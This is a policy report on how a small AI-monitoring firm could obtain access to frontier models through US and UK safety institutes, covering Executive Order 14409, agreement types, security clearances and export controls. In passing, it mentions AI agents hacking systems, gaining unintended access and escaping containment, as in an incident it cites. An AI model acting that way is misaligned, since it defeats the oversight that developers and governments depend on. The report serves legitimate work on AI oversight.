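Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The administration has publicly taken the same position, according to *License to model* (2026), a commentary by the law firm HSF Kramer. The Congressional Research Service also describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing and warns that the process could miss important models if major developers decline to take part.

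Critics argue that developers are not really free to decline. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later. Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, concludes that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He argues that these powers together amount to licensing, although no single step does.

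Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, shares this view and called the process a "de facto licensing regime", Nolan reports. An unnamed AI executive made the same complaint to Politico. The law-firm analysis on Mondaq had predicted that developers might feel compelled to take part, because refusing could bring national-security scrutiny and damage their reputations. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a source who said companies cooperate to stay in the government's "good graces".

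Section 3(c) does not settle the argument, because it limits only what section 3 authorises, and the export controls on Anthropic relied on other powers. The process is legally voluntary, and the published order contains no penalty for staying out, but the largest developers do seem to be under pressure to comply. It is harder to judge how much of that pressure comes from the framework, because the Anthropic and OpenAI cases both happened before it was complete. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the approvals "almost vibes-based". If he is right, officials were improvising in June, and the finished framework could make their decisions either more predictable or more demanding.

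The answer matters to containment firms because CAISI cannot make a reluctant developer accept one. Agencies that can delay a launch might be able to, for instance by encouraging the developer to admit a monitoring firm as a trusted partner before the model goes on sale. But so far, officials have reportedly used their influence to restrict access, by taking Anthropic's models off the market, narrowing the GPT-5.6 launch and keeping new models from UK AISI for a time. There is no public report of them pressing a developer to admit a security vendor.

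Secret selection also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines the government approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner while refusing the Democratic National Committee. A containment firm could likewise lose to a competitor without learning that the government had chosen between them.

Congress could replace the arrangement. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford say would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Both the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations to verify models. Lori Trahan, the congresswoman behind the FRONTIER Act, has argued that AI governance "belongs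 in a civilian agency", Nolan reports. Either bill could give outside testers a firmer legal basis than the order does, but Congress has passed neither, and a firm selling monitors might not count as independent.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists the other leaders as the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and the Defense Department's under secretary for research. None of them comes from the Commerce Department or NIST.

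The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. The Force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. One of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That subject is closer to containment than anything in section 3. Emil Michael, the Defense Department official, will build a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force's published tasks do not include selecting trusted partners, and its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

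The Force may create more work for containment firms through a separate agreement. On 29 September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pledge. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the pledge includes controls to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems. The signatories also promised external audits, board oversight and internal teams to check those controls.

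On 3 December, members of the Force met the signatories to set deadlines. Each company has until 31 December to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and to announce a process for putting its internal controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The twelve-person firm could offer its monitor as one of the internal controls or apply to be an auditor. It could not credibly do both for the same developer, because it would be auditing its own product. An auditor might get much more access to a developer's internal systems than a trusted partner would, but the developer would choose the auditor, and a large company with a deadline four weeks away would probably choose a firm it already knew.

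## Which legal agreements could bring a firm's tools and staff to a model?

Executive Order 14409 does not specify what kind of agreement a trusted partner would sign. Outside the order's process, CAISI and UK AISI would have to use ordinary government agreements for buying services, supporting research and borrowing staff. Any of these could create a legal relationship between the government and a containment firm, but none would bind a developer that had not signed it.

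### What NIST can sign

CAISI relies on the legal powers of NIST, its parent agency. The *National Institute of Standards and Technology Act* (1901), as amended through December 2022, lets NIST make contracts, CRADAs, grants, cooperative agreements and "other transactions" on terms it considers appropriate. CAISI can therefore use these agreements without waiting for Congress to authorise the centre itself. Other federal laws that also cover NIST allow it to run prize competitions and make temporary appointments.

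| US agreement | What the monitoring firm could do under it | Can the government pay the firm? | Is competition required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement contract | Work that NIST needs, such as building tests for monitors | Yes | Usually, with exceptions for urgent needs or a single capable supplier |
| Order under an existing contract | The same work, through a government catalogue or a larger contractor | Yes | Usually a short one among approved suppliers |
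| Small-business research award | Develop its own product on a subject the agency has chosen | Yes | Yes, for the first award |
| CRADA | Research shared with NIST's staff | No | No |
| Other transaction agreement | Research or a prototype, on negotiated terms | Yes | The NIST Act does not require it |
| Prize competition | Enter its monitor in a contest | Only if it wins | The contest itself |
| Guest researcher or temporary employee | Send an engineer to work at NIST | Usually not for a guest; an employee draws a salary | None for a guest; hiring rules apply to an employee |

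The twelve-person firm holds no government contract under which NIST could place an order. It could sell through a reseller, as Scale AI does through Carahsoft, or work as a subcontractor to a larger company. As a subcontractor, it would not have to submit its own bid, but the developer would have to accept a company that NIST had not chosen directly.

Small-business research awards look like a better match, because they fund products that a company plans to sell. The two federal programmes are Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) and Small Business Technology Transfer, which pairs small firms with research institutions. Their legal authority expired at the end of September 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026), President Trump signed a law on 13 April 2026 that restored both until 30 September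 2031. The Commerce Department, which includes NIST, runs only SBIR.

NIST was slow to restart its calls for proposals. Its page on the *Small Business Innovation Research Program (SBIR)* (2009), updated three days after the law, listed the last call as closed and gave no date for the next. Before the lapse, NIST had prepared its *FY26 NOFO Research Area Selection Page* (2025), which lists eight research areas. Jerry Coughter, writing for SSTI after the programmes returned, found that the Defense Department had resumed its calls but most other agencies had not. It is unclear whether NIST has opened a call since.

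Even with an open call, the firm would have to win a Phase I award and complete that project before applying for Phase II. After that, federal law allows an agency to give it a follow-on contract without another competition. The 2026 law also requires agencies to check applicants for foreign security risks. The firm could lose its award, for example, if one of its investors is on the government's list of Chinese military companies.

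CAISI has used cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) with Scale AI and OpenMined. NIST's guidance page, *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009), explains that NIST can contribute staff, facilities and equipment to the shared work, which can take place at NIST, the partner's premises or both. A CRADA is not a procurement contract, according to federal regulations republished by CustomsMobile, so NIST does not have to invite bids. NIST will consider virtually any organisation, but the partner must do its share of the research substantially in the United States. A British firm without American staff would struggle to meet that condition.

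A CRADA also gives the firm little certainty, because NIST's standard form, the *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), lets either side end the work with 30 days' notice. Those terms may suit a single experiment, but the firm could not safely plan several years of product development around them.

NIST has simpler agreements for smaller exchanges. Its *Collaborative Agreements* (2023) lists a non-disclosure agreement for sharing confidential knowledge with NIST and a software transfer agreement for programs the recipient will use non-commercially. A research collaboration agreement covers joint work with a simplified plan and can include confidentiality terms.

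An other transaction agreement could provide both negotiated terms and payment. Under the Department of Energy's *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612*, the department pays the recipient as it reaches agreed milestones, and can require it to cover part of the cost with non-federal money. A firm of twelve people could struggle to raise that share, though the sample also accepts in-kind contributions.

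Agencies differ in how freely they can use this kind of agreement. MITRE's *Agencies Authorized to Use OT's*, a list from a non-profit that advises the US government, shows no restrictions for NASA, while the National Science Foundation can use it only for the work of one directorate. Congress amended NIST's power in 2022 through the "Other transactions authority" section of the CHIPS and Science Act. The commerce secretary must report every year on when NIST used the power and for what purpose, according to the statutory notes that CustomsMobile reproduces. NIST does not appear to have announced such an agreement with a containment firm.

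A prize lets the government pay for a result without first picking a supplier. A 2010 law lets federal agencies hold prize competitions, but a company can win money only if its main place of business is in the United States. CAISI could offer a prize for the monitor that catches the most violations by an agent. Developers might supply the models, as they have for Gray Swan's contests, but the law would not require them to.

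### What UK AISI can sign

DSIT, UK AISI's parent department, signs the institute's contracts. The Procurement Act 2023 has governed new purchases since 24 February 2025. DSIT's 2024 contracts with Pattern Labs, Gray Swan and Faculty came under older rules, although the Act kept several of the main ideas.

| UK agreement | What the monitoring firm could do under it | Can the government pay the firm? | Is competition required? |
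|---|---|---|---|
| Contract under the Procurement Act | Supply tests, advice or a monitor | Yes | Yes, unless the Act allows a direct award |
| Call-off (an order under a framework agreement) | The same, if the firm is already on the framework | Yes | Usually among the framework's suppliers |
| Research contract | A study whose results benefit the public | Yes | Not under the Act, if the research exemption applies |
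| Grant | Its own research project | Yes | Government policy expects it in most cases |
| Secondment | Lend an engineer to UK AISI | DSIT can repay the engineer's wages | No tender |

A framework agreement sets terms in advance with a group of suppliers. It can shut out a new firm for years, because many frameworks do not admit anyone after they begin. The Act also provides for dynamic markets, which are lists of approved suppliers that a qualifying firm can join at any time. These would suit the twelve-person firm better.

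In a direct award, a department chooses its supplier without a competition. The Act permits this when only one supplier can do the work for technical reasons, and DSIT gave a similar justification for its first contract with Pattern Labs. The Act also permits direct awards for prototypes and other novel goods or services that a public body wants to test or develop. A monitor for agents running on an unreleased model could plausibly qualify. DSIT would normally have to publish a notice before signing, so the firm's competitors could object.

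Urgency is harder to argue. The need must be extreme, and DSIT must not have caused it or been able to foresee it. Developers release models so regularly that UK AISI can foresee needing monitors for the next one, even though it sometimes has less than a week with a new model. An accident like the Hugging Face attack would make a better case, particularly if the agents had still not been contained and the firm had the only product that could detect them.

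DSIT could exempt a contract from the Act altogether if it decided that applying the Act would be against the interests of national security. UK AISI works on hacking and weapons risks, so the exemption could cover a confidential test of defences against a dangerous model. DSIT would find it harder to use the exemption to help one company improve a commercial product.

The Act also exempts research and development services that are meant to benefit the public. A study of how monitors fail, with published findings, fits this description better than repairs to the firm's own code. A grant would leave the firm freer, because DSIT would be supporting the firm's own project rather than buying a service. But a grant to a company with a product to sell may count as a subsidy, in which case DSIT would also have to check it against the Subsidy Control Act 2022.

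### Getting the developer's signature

If NIST promised the twelve-person firm two weeks of access to an unreleased model, OpenAI would not be obliged to supply it, and NIST would still be bound by its own promises to OpenAI.

NIST's standard CRADA shows how strict those promises can be. NIST may use a company's proprietary information only for the purposes in the research plan, and may not pass it to another firm without the company's written consent unless the law requires disclosure. NIST also warns its scientists that improperly disclosing it is a crime under the Trade Secrets Act. They may not share it even with a colleague doing similar research who has not signed the non-disclosure agreement. Developers' agreements with CAISI may have different terms, but NIST declined to release the 2024 memoranda because of "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic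 to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024).

One solution is for the institute, the developer and the firm to sign a single agreement. NIST's rules allow a CRADA to have more than one outside partner, so CAISI could use its usual instrument for this. An other transaction agreement could also have three parties, and would allow CAISI to pay the firm. A workable agreement might run as follows:

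1. The developer permits a fixed set of experiments on a named model and specifies the access level.
2. The institute provides the computers, or connects to the developer's, and supervises the work.
3. The firm accepts limits on what its software may read and what its staff may take away.
4. The developer reviews the records before any leave the institute, within an agreed number of days.
5. All three agree on what happens when a newer model replaces the one under test.

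With a single document, every party would know what the others had accepted. If the document was legally binding, the firm could also hold the developer to its promises. But three organisations would have to negotiate it, and one of them has no lawyer on staff. The firm would also need a separate agreement for each developer whose models it wanted to use.

Alternatively, the institute's agreement with a developer could include a clause admitting contractors. NIST has published a working example, the *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement*, for a much less sensitive purpose. It covers a research programme that assesses the risks of AI dialogue systems, using tasks such as planning meals and discussing television programmes without spoilers. A participating company keeps its system on its own servers and gives NIST the software and credentials to connect to it.

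NIST states in the ARIA agreement that it intends to hire contractors to build and run the testing interface, coordinate the test users and remove personal details from the logs before NIST gets them. The company accepts this by signing. NIST remains responsible for its obligations even when a contractor carries them out.

The ARIA agreement describes the contractors' tasks but names no contractor, so NIST could replace one without asking every participating company. A frontier developer would probably insist on approving each firm, at least for an unreleased model. It would also object to how ARIA treats the system's answers, which are classed as non-proprietary and which NIST may publish. Contractors who read ARIA's logs learn nothing the participating company regards as secret, but an unreleased model's answers may be what its developer most wants to protect.

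A clause like ARIA's would let contractors carry out NIST's research, but the twelve-person firm would need further permission to use the logs to improve its monitor. In Britain, an agreement could also give approved firms rights of their own, because the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets an outsider enforce a contract term meant to benefit it. The developer would have to accept such a term in a binding contract, and companies often exclude the Act when they negotiate.

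The firm could instead work for the institute under one contract and sign a separate agreement with the developer. US procurement rules already use this approach. *Obtaining access to proprietary information*, part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, requires contractors that see other companies' proprietary information while advising the government to make agreements with those companies to protect it. The government has been rewriting the regulation since 2025, so a new contract might use different wording.

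Under the Defense Department's supplement, also titled *Obtaining access to proprietary information*, contractors that handle another company's restricted technical data or software may have to sign a non-disclosure agreement directly with that company. The government's contracting officer does not need to obtain a copy or check that the two sides signed it properly.

These rules assume that the government already has the right to show the contractor the information. The twelve-person firm's direct agreement with the developer would have to grant access as well as impose secrecy. This requires more of the developer, but lets it control which firm it admits and on what terms. A direct agreement is probably the easiest of these arrangements to obtain for one firm. A contractor clause would help more firms, because the institute would negotiate it once with each developer and could then use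 it for every supplier that met the conditions.

### Admitting the software

A developer might give a firm's software access to a model without giving the firm's engineers access. The institute would need to know what the program does, which files it can open and whether it connects to outside systems. The developer would need to agree to what the program could read. A monitor that only checks network addresses needs much less access than one that reads the model's reasoning.

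The permissions required also depend on where the monitor runs. If it runs on the institute's computers and reads a copy of the agent's output, the institute can approve the installation and the developer need only permit the reading. Installing it in the developer's own systems requires much more trust. Even NIST gets no administrator privileges under the ARIA agreement and may not change anything in a participating company's system. A developer with a similar rule would have to make an exception to let a monitor halt one of its agents.

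Some agreements are well suited to a firm that supplies a tool but no staff. NIST's software transfer agreement could cover a monitor that the institute's staff run for non-commercial research. The US Navy also has a limited-purpose CRADA, which the Naval Postgraduate School's *CRADAs* describes as an exchange of existing equipment, data or materials with no joint work. It rests on the same federal statute as NIST's CRADAs, so NIST could probably write a similar agreement under which the firm would lend its monitor and NIST would return the test results.

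Many commercial monitoring products send records back to the vendor so that engineers can diagnose faults. If the institute left that function on, the firm's staff could read the agent's actions from their own office without approval to see the model. The agreement would have to forbid outgoing data or treat the people who receive it as participants. Software updates raise a similar problem because a new version might read or send data that the approved version did not. The firm could deliver each update as a file for the institute to check and install, but repairs would then take longer than the firm's ordinary customers expect.

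### Admitting the staff

Whether a person is approved depends on their citizenship, background, conflicts of interest and what they may remember afterwards. A Commerce Department privacy notice lists several groups of outsiders with access to NIST's sites, including guest researchers, research associates under CRADAs and contractors' employees. An engineer's rights depend partly on which group they join.

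NIST accepts employees of for-profit companies as domestic guest researchers if they are technically qualified US citizens working with its staff on a project of mutual interest. Citizens of other countries use a different agreement. The sponsor can be the researcher's employer or, according to NIST's form guidance, an organisation that has signed a CRADA. The host division at NIST sets the length of the stay, writes a work plan and decides whether a security investigation is needed, according to NIST's *NAIS Supporting Statement* (2024).

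A guest researcher could still spend months at NIST without seeing a frontier model. NIST's *Domestic Associate Agreement* (2015) bars guests from CRADA projects, and from other projects that may involve another organisation's trade secrets, unless NIST approves an explicit exception. An unreleased model almost certainly involves trade secrets. Most guests also give up any claim to pay from the government, so the twelve-person firm would keep paying its engineer's salary while losing the engineer's work.

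The firm would do better to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) and name its engineer to its project team, or to send the engineer under a procurement contract. Under the standard CRADA, team members must follow NIST's safety, security and conduct rules while on NIST property, but they remain the firm's employees. The developer would still have to give them access to its model.

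NIST could also appoint the engineer as a temporary federal employee. That might satisfy a developer whose agreement allows only government evaluators, but it would not help the firm much. US conflict-of-interest law generally prevents federal employees from working on government matters that affect the finances of an outside employer or a company they have arranged to join. An engineer on leave from the firm could therefore test other things, but probably not the firm's monitor. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act also lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state and local governments and some non-profits, but not from ordinary companies.

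A British secondment has similar limits. The engineer would stay on the firm's payroll while working under UK AISI's direction, and DSIT would have to keep the engineer from learning anything that gave the firm an unfair advantage in a later competition. The developer might also ask UK AISI to keep the engineer away from any model the firm hoped to sell a monitor for.

### Which agreement would suit the monitoring firm?

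If CAISI wanted to hire the twelve-person firm, it would most naturally use a procurement contract or a subcontract. In Britain, DSIT could use a contract under the Procurement Act, perhaps as a direct award for a prototype. In either country, the developer's agreement would need a clause admitting contractors, or the firm would need a separate agreement with the developer. The firm could begin by supplying software and test designs, which the institute could use while the developer considered whether to admit the firm's engineers.

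CAISI could pass model access on to a firm through an other transaction agreement that the developer also signed. A three-party CRADA would be more familiar to NIST, but the firm would earn no income from the project. UK AISI could combine a grant with a three-way access agreement, because the grant could support the firm's own product research. In each case, the agreement would have to state that the firm may use what it learns in products it sells.

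NIST already hosts outsiders' research in other fields. The NIST Act lets it operate national user facilities, and its neutron research centre in Maryland admits visiting scientists who bring their own experiments. CAISI could run a similar facility for AI models, where a vendor would apply for time, bring a monitor and leave with approved results. But developers could withdraw the models that facility would depend on, whereas NIST runs its own neutron source.

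Vouching requires the least from a developer at first. The firm could explain its detection method to CAISI under a non-disclosure agreement and lend its monitor for tests on public models. The NIST Act supports this kind of work by letting NIST evaluate "promising inventions and other novel technical concepts" from small companies and help those with commercial promise.

NIST's standard CRADA, like its consortium agreement, rules out any endorsement of a partner's product. CAISI could still tell a developer how many violations a firm's monitor caught and how many false alarms it raised, if the firm agreed to share those figures.

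## How long would procurement and security clearance take?

A containment firm could spend months getting a government contract and months more getting a security clearance. It can often avoid the second wait, because much of the useful work on frontier models does not involve classified information.

### When the work needs a clearance

A security clearance is a government's approval for a person to see classified information. An unreleased frontier model is its developer's trade secret, but that does not make it classified. If CAISI invited the twelve-person monitoring firm to test its product on such a model in an ordinary laboratory, its engineers would need the developer's consent and have to pass NIST's visitor checks, but they would not need a clearance.

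Executive Order 14409 calls for a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. An engineer would need a clearance to read its questions or learn how close a model came to the threshold. The need for clearance could also depend on where a test is run. NIST announced in May 2026 that CAISI's agreements with developers support testing in classified environments. On a classified network, even a plain record of what an agent did would normally stay with cleared staff until someone approved its release.

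It is less clear whether a trusted partner under the order would need a clearance. The threshold is classified, but a model that passes it could still be an ordinary commercial product that a partner could use without seeing the benchmark.

CAISI could not have the firm cleared just to reassure a developer, because the firm's work has to involve classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles most US contractor clearances, drops a company's application if the contract requires only background checks, computer accounts or entry to a building.

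### Clearing people in the United States

The United States has three levels of security clearance: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. With narrow exceptions, only US citizens can hold one. A government agency or an employer with its own clearance has to request one for an engineer. Investigators then check the engineer's background, and adjudicators decide whether to grant the clearance.

In September 2026, contractors' employees waited an average of 197 days for a first Secret clearance and 243 days for Top Secret, according to ClearanceJobs, a careers site for cleared workers. For Secret clearance, the investigation took 59 of those days and the adjudication that followed took 117, more than half the wait.

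Other official figures look much better, mainly because they measure something different.

| Figure | Secret | Top Secret | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCSA, September 2026 | 197 days | 243 days | Whole process, average of all contractor cases |
| DCSA, October to December 2025 | 156 days | 227 days | Whole process, fastest 90% of contractor cases |
| Government-wide, progress report for the same quarter | 92 days | 205 days | Whole process, across federal agencies |
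| DCSA, April to June 2026 | 40 days | 60 days | Investigation only, under the older "fastest 90%" method |

The second row, from ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), excludes the slowest tenth of cases, so comparing the first two rows does not show how much waits have grown. Jones notes in *DCSA Processing Times* that officials changed the government-wide figure for Secret clearances from 104 days to 92 without explanation. The investigation times are from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, which warns that they will rise when the council starts counting every case.

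The underlying records also contain errors. *Personnel Security Clearances*, from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives examples of inaccurate data on both pending and completed adjudications. The September averages are the safest for the twelve-person firm to plan with because they cover contractors and include the slow cases.

Delay is a bigger concern for the firm than refusal. At a March 2026 meeting of the government and industry committee that advises on contractor security, an official said that 98% of clearance applications and reinvestigations ended favourably. Another said that DCSA had worked through its investigations so quickly that cases piled up at the next stage, adjudication. About 9,000 cases at the level used for Secret and 3,000 at the level used for Top Secret were waiting there, according to the *National Industrial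 Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the rules for classified work by contractors.

The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of workers going through vetting can start their jobs early, on a preliminary decision, though only about half of agencies supplied data. Starting work does not by itself give them access to classified material. An engineer could, for example, write tests on public models while still barred from the classified laboratory.

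### Clearing the company

A US contractor also needs a facility clearance, which is government approval of the company itself, before its staff can do classified work. DCSA looks at who owns the company, who runs it and who can influence its decisions. According to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), DCSA does this for the Defense Department and 35 other agencies, including the Commerce Department, NIST's parent. If CAISI wanted the firm cleared, the request would therefore probably go to DCSA.

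The firm cannot make that request itself. Jones, in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide from a job board for cleared workers, describes a process that works roughly as follows:

1. A government agency or a cleared contractor sponsors the firm and shows that the work requires access to classified information.
2. DCSA accepts the sponsorship and sends the firm a welcome email, which starts the clock.
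3. By day 20, the firm submits its ownership charts, governance documents and forms.
4. By day 45, its key managers submit their investigation requests and fingerprints.
5. DCSA decides which managers need clearances, reviews any foreign ownership and makes its decision on the company.

The monitoring firm must fill three posts with cleared people: a senior manager, a security officer and an official responsible for insider threats. One employee can hold more than one of these posts, which helps a firm of twelve people. But none of its managers has a clearance, so the firm would have to wait for them to be cleared.

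DCSA says it cannot give an average time for the whole process because cases vary so much. Its deadlines cover the firm's paperwork but not DCSA's own decision. In an older Department of Defense outline, officials phone the firm between days 5 and 10 to help it identify the right documents. Even so, DCSA returns 67% of the 1,500 to 1,700 packages it handles each year because something is missing or incomplete. For instance, companies often send a chart of their employees when DCSA wants a chart of their owners.

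Processing a facility clearance is free, but the firm has to pay for the staff time and security measures that the rules require. The clearance would give a developer some useful information about the firm's ownership and managers, but the firm cannot advertise it.

### Foreign ownership

A foreign investor could delay or prevent the clearance. If DCSA finds that foreign owners could control or influence the firm, the firm is ineligible until it reduces that influence enough to satisfy DCSA. Even a silent investor counts as a key manager if they can veto board decisions. If a British fund owned 15% of the monitoring firm and had such a veto, DCSA might require the firm to remove the veto or keep the fund away from classified work.

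Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a law firm's primer for young companies, suggests limiting foreign investment early and scrutinizing foreign customers. Some companies set up a separate subsidiary for US government work, which could protect the classified project without making the whole firm give up its foreign investors. However, a staff of twelve would then have to run two companies.

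The disclosure form is also a burden. At the March meeting, an industry representative complained that one question, on agreements with foreign persons, was so broad that answering it took companies months. The monitoring firm has fewer agreements than a large defence supplier, but if it sells software online, it may have customers in dozens of countries and no lawyer to decide which contracts the question covers.

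### The British system

British vetting has different levels and puts more weight on where an applicant has lived. Most people who work with government assets first pass the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, which covers identity, the right to work, employment history and criminal records. It is a pre-employment check and not a formal clearance. The main levels above it are:

| Level | Typical use | Usual UK residence |
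|---|---|---|
| Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) | Work close to public figures, sensitive sites or information useful to terrorists | 3 years |
| Security Check (SC) | Regular access to SECRET material | 5 years |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Regular access to TOP SECRET material | 10 years |

SC clearance does not automatically require British citizenship, although a particular post may. A French engineer who has lived in London for eight years could therefore qualify, while a British engineer who has just returned from a decade in California could have difficulty meeting the residence requirement. Departments can make exceptions to the residence periods.

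UK Security Vetting carries out most of these checks. In the early 2020s it aimed to complete an SC in about 25 working days and a DV in about 95, and it often missed the DV target. Those targets are too old to predict a wait in late 2026, but they suggest that an SC might take weeks, while a US Secret clearance takes more than six months.

A British company needs a Facility Security Clearance, formerly called List X status, to hold SECRET or more sensitive material on its own premises. It needs a sponsor, usually the public body or main contractor that wants the work done, and British officials also consider foreign ownership. If the monitoring firm's engineers worked only at UK AISI's offices, they might need personal vetting, but the company might not need a clearance. That would save much time compared with the US system, in which the company normally needs its own clearance even when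 all the classified work happens on someone else's site.

### Contract first or clearance first?

US rules give small firms some ways around needing a clearance to win the contract that would qualify them for one. A firm can usually bid without a facility clearance if the bidding documents are unclassified, and it needs the clearance only to do the work. If bidders have to see classified material, a sponsor can start the clearance process during the competition.

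The circle is mostly a practical problem. If a new model is due next month, a CAISI official choosing between two good monitors would have an obvious reason to pick the one that can start at once. The other firm could be entitled to bid and still lose because of the wait.

The monitoring firm's best option is probably to work as a subcontractor to a company that already has a clearance and could sponsor it. If the firm needs a clearance it does not have, the rules require the main contractor to ask for the process to begin. In the meantime, the firm could start on the unclassified parts of the project.

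DCSA can also grant an interim clearance, or a limited one for a single contract if the agency shows a compelling need and accepts the risk. An urgent containment failure might meet that test, but a routine evaluation of the next model probably would not.

Shared premises can give a cleared firm somewhere to do classified work, which it needs because permission to see classified information does not include permission to store it. An industry representative told the March meeting that accrediting a facility still took 12 to 18 months. Accrediting computer systems for classified work was faster, taking 64 days on average. According to ISOO, a US law for 2025 set up a pilot programme in which small contractors and universities can rent systems approved for Secret and Top Secret work instead of building their own. About 5,000 cleared facilities, or 40% of those in the US programme, already hold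 no classified material on site.

Even a rented system would need hardware that can run a frontier model. A supplier might offer a secure desk and an ordinary server, but CAISI or the developer would probably have to provide the expensive AI chips.

CAISI could also split a task so that the firm never touches the classified part. The firm's engineers might develop their monitor on public models with simulated break-ins. Cleared government staff would then install the monitor in the classified laboratory, run it against the real benchmark and report how many harmful actions it missed. The firm would need no clearance, but its engineers would again get only totals, not the records they need to fix the monitor.

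### Nationality limits and the June directive

Nationality can prevent an engineer from accessing a model even when none of the work is classified. The US Commerce Department's export directive of 12 June 2026 required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, whether a customer or one of its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. RUSI, a British defence think tank, quotes the directive in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* as covering "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States".

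Anthropic responded by shutting both models down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, after 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). If the twelve-person firm had been testing its monitor on Fable 5, its American engineers would have lost access too.

A developer that could reliably check nationality might instead have kept the models running for Americans. The firm would then have had to separate its staff by nationality. If three of its twelve employees were foreign, those three could not have run the model and, as a precaution, should not have read detailed records from it. The wording would have mattered to any permanent residents on the staff. Rasser uses the term "foreign person", which normally excludes them under US export rules, while RUSI's quotation refers to any "foreign national".

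A British clearance would not have helped, because an engineer with Developed Vetting working on UK AISI's most sensitive projects would still have been a foreign national under the directive.

The legal basis for the order is doubtful. The government cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and rules that treat showing certain technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. It is unsettled whether those rules cover a person who types questions into a model on an American server. In that case the software never leaves the country, according to a *Harvard Law Review* analysis that Rasser cites.

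Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that no law the government could plausibly rely on allowed the directive. One such law, which gives the president emergency economic powers, excludes "informational materials". Legion also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic or political importance. That doctrine was central to the case in which the Supreme Court struck down the administration's emergency tariffs in February.

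These arguments look fairly strong against a rule that covers ordinary commercial use of a model. They might be weaker against a rule that restricts access to a model's weights, since copying the weights abroad is much closer to a normal export. Either way, a lawsuit is too slow to help a short project. Legion filed its case 11 days after the order, and Fable 5 was available again a week later. A firm with two weeks of access would have lost all of it before a court could rule.

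A licence could in principle let named foreign engineers continue. But the firm would need to apply for it, or persuade the developer to, and would have no reason to expect an answer in time. The simplest precaution is to have at least two US citizens on staff who can run every test and understand every part of the monitor.

### How long does it take to award the agreement?

The type of agreement largely determines how long the firm waits before any clearance begins. In Britain, the Procurement Act usually gives firms in an open competition at least 25 days to bid, and DSIT must normally wait eight working days between announcing the winner and signing. An order under an existing framework can avoid both periods. Long-standing US rules, which the government is now rewriting, generally require 15 days' notice before a large competition opens and then 30 days for bids.

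These are minimums, because officials also have to write the requirement, find the money, read the bids and answer complaints. This work can easily take longer than the bidding.

How long a CRADA takes depends on how quickly the parties agree on its terms. The same is true of a NIST other transaction agreement, unless NIST chooses to invite competing proposals. Either could take weeks longer if a developer also has to sign. A small-business research award can take even longer if NIST has no suitable call open.

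### Three timelines for the monitoring firm

Suppose CAISI decides on 1 January that it wants the twelve-person firm's monitor. The timelines below assume six weeks for an order under an existing contract, 26 weeks for a new competition and two weeks to install and check the software. These figures are illustrative, while the clearance times are DCSA's averages from September 2026. The timelines also assume that the developer agrees while the contract is under way, so its approval adds no time.

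| Stage | Order under an existing contract, no clearance | New competition, cleared staff | New competition, full facility clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award | 42 days | 182 days | 182 days |
| Company's clearance paperwork | None | None | 45 days |
| Secret clearance | None | 197 days | 197 days |
| Installation and checks | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| **Total** | **56 days** | **393 days** | **438 days** |
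| **Work begins** | **Late February** | **Late January of the next year** | **Mid-March of the next year** |

In the first timeline, the firm is a subcontractor to a company that already works for NIST. The firm's engineers use an unreleased but unclassified model on CAISI's computers. They have the fewest forms to fill in, and the order takes most of the eight weeks.

The second timeline needs a cleared company to lead the bid, because the monitoring firm cannot request clearances for its own employees. The lead company hires two of the firm's engineers part-time and requests their clearances after winning the contract. Awarding the contract takes half a year, and the clearances take slightly longer. Top Secret clearances would add 46 days. If DCSA allowed temporary access, the engineers might start months earlier.

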